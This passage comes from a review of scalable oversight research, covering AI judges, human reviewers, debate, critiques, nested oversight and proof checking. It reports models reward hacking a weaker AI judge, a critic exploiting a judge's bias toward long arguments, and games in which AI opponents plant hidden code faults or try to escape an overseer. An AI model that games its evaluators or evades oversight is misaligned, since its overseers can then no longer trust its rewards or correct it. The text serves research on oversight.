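Here the difference is 0.30 − 0.05, or 0.25 points. Correct outputs still score higher on average, so random mistakes by the reviewers would slow the training but not send it in the wrong direction. The developer could also ask a specialist to re-examine the 55 flagged outputs, which would remove most of the mistaken penalties but would not catch the 14 approved errors.

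Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If 10 of the 20 errors were arithmetic slips and 10 were invented citations, and reviewers caught 6 of the slips but none of the citations, the table would look the same. But reviewers would approve every output with an invented citation and only 95% of correct outputs, so training would favour invented citations.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of problem with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Google model on competition-style maths problems, rewarding it when a weaker model judged its answers correct. They had the true answers but kept them out of the training. The rewards kept rising during training, but the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's real accuracy peaked and then fell. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. A developer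 who saw only the rewards would have thought the training was going well. Wen and colleagues reported a similar effect on human reviewers, but bugs in their training make the figures unreliable.

### Whether people can still find the errors

In an encouraging early result, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. They used *sandwiching*, in which experts supply the right answers so that researchers can measure how well less knowledgeable judges do on questions that are too hard for them.

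In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations. On a test of factual knowledge, people who got the right answer averaged 4.5 conversation turns, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest among people who hadn't talked to the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

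If a person answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest, the pair can be more accurate than either alone, even if no one examines the model's reasoning. Suppose the person knows the answer to 20% of the questions, and the model is right 60% of the time both on those questions and on the others. The pair will then be right 68% of the time. But the person catches errors only on questions they could already answer, so they will catch none once the model gets all of those right.

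The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the same pattern could appear even if talking to the model helped. The strategy also can't explain the results from the other half of the original experiment, in which participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. In that half, conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy.

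A more recent study suggests that people still know a few things that models get wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,886 questions on general knowledge, factual claims, long documents and deception. On the eight datasets they used to combine answers, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of people recruited online.

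The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, or roughly 29% of the AI's errors. A perfect method for choosing between the two answers would therefore have reached about 78% accuracy. The best method Xu and colleagues tried, which used each side's confidence, reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The study was far too small to establish a gain of that size. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

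People did relatively well on some of those deception questions. In one set of conversations, they were right 83.3% of the time, about the same as the AI's 81.7%. They tended to notice social manipulation, while the AI noticed technical threats. This is a reason to keep people involved, but the participants weren't specialists and GPT-5-mini is much weaker than the best current models.

Jain and colleagues had more success in choosing which cases to send to people. They asked people and an AI fact-checker to judge 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

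People never saw the AI's other errors under this arrangement. The accuracy figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which only about 111 were among the 280 sentences. So it was fairly confident about more than half of its errors. Even perfect human judgment on the 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends testing oversight methods on answers that a model gets wrong with high confidence.

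### Whether help from AI works when the AI is wrong

An assistant may make people more accurate on average but worse at catching its errors, as CORA did with the dermatologists who used it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* argues that assistance for oversight must make errors easier to detect and that the resulting corrections must be preserved. If assistance leads people to repeat the model's mistakes, training on their feedback may reward those mistakes.

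Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which people knew the model was usually right. In one, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, which had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers.

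People who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, which was not a significant difference. Always accepting the model's original answer would have scored 75%. The arguments did help on questions the model had got wrong.

A longer version of the paper (2025) gives enough detail to estimate how many errors people caught. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (38%) answered it correctly. Participants also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers, which gives a d′ of only about 0.6. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so people could succeed by believing it. In 40 of the successes (21% of the 192), people drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from what the model told them.

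The other experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning first, and knew that it was usually right. Half also received six AI-written questions to research, meant to help them check the answer.

People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. So after roughly 1,700 hours of research, people were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

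People's research also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many said this was because they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction justifies trusting an answer a little more if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. But people who correctly judged how much their searches revealed should not, on average, have become more confident in wrong answers, so these participants apparently treated weak evidence as strong. Specialists thought only 39% of the suggested questions on the wrong answers would have helped a non-specialist find the truth, so many people were also looking in the wrong places.

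Xu and colleagues tested a different kind of help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. They showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's own answer was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could easily be chance. People tended to fix on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

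The most promising result comes from Jain and colleagues, who compared nine ways of showing the fact-checker's work. The best showed its search results and quotations from the web pages it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict.

| Raters' accuracy on the 280 least certain sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations only | 79.3% | 64.0% |

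The improvement when the AI was right is statistically significant, but the difference when it was wrong is not, so the experiment shows neither harm nor a clear improvement in catching the AI's errors. When raters also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did even better when the AI was right (86%) but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

The quotations no longer helped in a later round of the study, when the pool of raters had more practice and unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together now made people less accurate overall. The rise in unaided accuracy suggests that practice works, although weaker raters may also have dropped out of the pool. A developer can't assume that assistance designed for beginners will still help them after a few months.

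### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018 so that people wouldn't have to rely on one AI's account. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which is right. They hoped it would be easier to expose a false claim than to defend one against a capable opponent.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on disputed claims about COVID-19. Of the 68 judges, half held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half held sceptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued over a claim. In others, an arrangement called *consultancy*, a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time. Judges could ask questions in both.

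With debate, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, but that average combines two large, opposite changes, which can be calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Judges' accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser argues for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser argues for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

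Debate looks much better than a single adviser here partly because the adviser was wrong so often. If judges always responded as they did in this experiment, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to higher average accuracy than debate. In a related criticism of this research, Recchia and colleagues said they knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method with human judges had beaten a leading model that simply argues for the answer it favours.

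However, the difference in reward between right and wrong answers is a better measure of a training signal than average accuracy. With the single adviser, judges accepted 84% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, so if each accepted answer earned one point, a right answer would earn about 0.21 points more on average than a wrong one. With debate, the difference would be about 0.40 if judges were equally accurate whichever side was right. Debate could therefore be a better way to train a model even when people who only want the right answer would do better with a reliable adviser.

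The newest human results are positive but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total on little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a false belief about the general topic. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

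| Judges' accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements with debate are statistically significant. The percentages for individual judges correspond to 38 of 92 people being right at first and 53 at the end. But a rough 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from 48% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from a coin toss. The final gap between debate and the single adviser could also easily be due to chance, though people with the single adviser began with more right answers and so had less room to improve.

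Letting people discuss a debate after reading it barely changed their accuracy. Voting did better and didn't require the judges to meet. People's confidence was also informative. When they rated it at least 85 out of 100, their judgments were right 75% of the time. A developer might train a model only on those judgments, but they made up just 28% of the total, and the model would get no feedback on the questions people found hardest.

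Debate doesn't always help. When Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers a one-round debate, the fact-checkers were no more accurate than without help, whether the AI's original verdict was right or wrong. None of these human experiments involved errors as rare as one in 50, so they don't show whether judges would stay alert through a long series of debates in which the model's preferred answer was nearly always right.

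### Critiques written by AI

A *critique* is a simpler form of help, in which one AI points out possible faults in another's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critiques on programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

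The critic helped with three of the five pairs of models. For those pairs, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. So the critic helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones, and didn't just make it reject more answers overall. Later rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, which suggests that one independent critique gives most of the benefit with less effort.

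In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement without investigating it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but if people behave similarly, teaching reviewers to test a specific objection might be more useful than teaching them to find every error unaided. Some of the AI's objections would need to be wrong during practice, because critics can report problems that don't exist. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code despite this tendency.

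Kenton and colleagues went further and trained a model through debate, with a critic arguing against its answers. The AI judge stayed accurate for much longer than without the critic. The model's peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model using the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The model's accuracy also held up better as training continued.

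The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it began to win almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they also prevented the critic from explaining complicated objections. Length may influence people less than it influenced this judge, but the earlier research on persuasive answers suggests that it still has some effect.

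### Whether the results extend to stronger systems

The experiments with human judges mostly test people on questions that experts can already answer. They therefore provide more evidence about the gap between a lay person and an expert than about the gap between an expert and a system that surpasses every expert.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success depends on this gap. They had AI models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which

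overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time. But a model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general ability, so some games favour the overseer more than others. The researchers used these relationships to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent whose *general* rating is 400 points higher.

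| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the secret culprit in a group (the party game Mafia) | 13.5% |
| Spotting a hidden fault planted in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

These rates fall further as the opponent becomes stronger. The debate figure is also less impressive than it looks beside the others, because a judge guessing at random would be right about half the time.

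The estimates allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer in a game has a built-in advantage of 400 points over an opponent of equal general ability. If the opponent's general ability is 400 points higher, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points makes each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the overall rate falls to 52%. Without the built-in advantage, adding steps always lowers the overall rate.

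All the players in these games were AI models, and the general ratings came from a website where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. Nobody has given human professionals a comparable rating, so we can't use the table to predict how a radiologist or programmer would do. The games are also simpler than real oversight. Stronger models did better at planting faults in code mainly because more of their faults worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot.

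Other research suggests that the form of help affects whether judges become more accurate as models improve. According to Recchia and colleagues, an earlier study by Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more with stronger single advisers, which made the judges less accurate when researchers assigned the adviser's side at random. But Carro and colleagues note that making debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy in the same study. The debaters could help by quoting a text that the judges couldn't see. This advantage may not carry over to problems where everyone has the same information and the judge can't follow the reasoning.

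Elasky and colleagues also cite a finding that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise but are themselves better critics. Whether oversight gets easier or harder then depends on which ability grows faster, and small experiments with current models can't settle that. Errors an AI made deliberately could also lack the cues people are trained to look for, such as the contradictions that helped Recchia and colleagues' participants.

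### Giving people a different task

Supporters of scalable oversight can reply that much of this evidence tests the wrong task, which is finding errors unaided. A person who could never have found an error may still be able to confirm it once a critic has pointed to the line. A reviewer's falling unaided detection rate would then be much less worrying, as long as the critic finds the errors that matter and the person checks what it reports.

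*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that people judge a critique of a critique when the original answer is too hard for them to judge. It suggests this could work because people are often better at comparing two things than at judging one by itself. The method still needs critics that can identify the serious errors, or each new critique may only repeat the opinions in the one before it.

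Another reply is that people can judge a large task by splitting it into parts. Xu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5-mini divide each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. The AI answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI combined the results. This method was more accurate than unaided people answering the whole question, by 10 percentage points on questions that required web searches, 25 points on long stories and 18 points on very hard academic questions. But on the long stories, the AI passed only 0.5% of the smaller questions to people, so that gain probably came almost entirely from the AI's own answers. The method was 42 points less accurate than unaided people on graduate-level science questions and no more accurate on the three sets of deception questions. The experiment used only the 10% or 20% of each dataset where the AI was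 least confident, so some of these figures depend on about a dozen questions.

The failure on deception shows that someone has to check whether the smaller questions together cover the original one, and that may be as hard as answering it. When the conversation was about gardening, for example, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening advice. None of them covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so the people answering them had no chance to notice.

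Machine-checked proofs change the task most completely. A programmer or an AI writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what a program must do, and the AI then supplies a proof that the program always does it. A small, well-tested checking program confirms every step, so nobody has to read the proof, however long or clever it is. Unlike a human reviewer, the checker doesn't become less reliable after hours of work or a long run of correct proofs.

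People still have to check that the specification matches what they want. In the gym timetable example, the faulty function merged back-to-back classes. A reasonable-looking specification might require that the list cover exactly the times when the room is in use and that no two entries overlap. The faulty function meets both requirements, since 9–11 covers the same time as 9–10 and 10–11. An AI could therefore correctly prove that the function meets the specification even though the timetable is wrong.

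A reviewer would have to notice that the specification omits the rule about back-to-back classes, and 11 of 12 participants in the coding-agent experiment failed to correct much the same omission. But the specification is short, and the gym can reuse it for every later version of the program, so it can reasonably have several people examine it carefully. Nobody can yet write a specification that would let a computer prove that a spot on a scan is harmless or that a legal strategy is wise.
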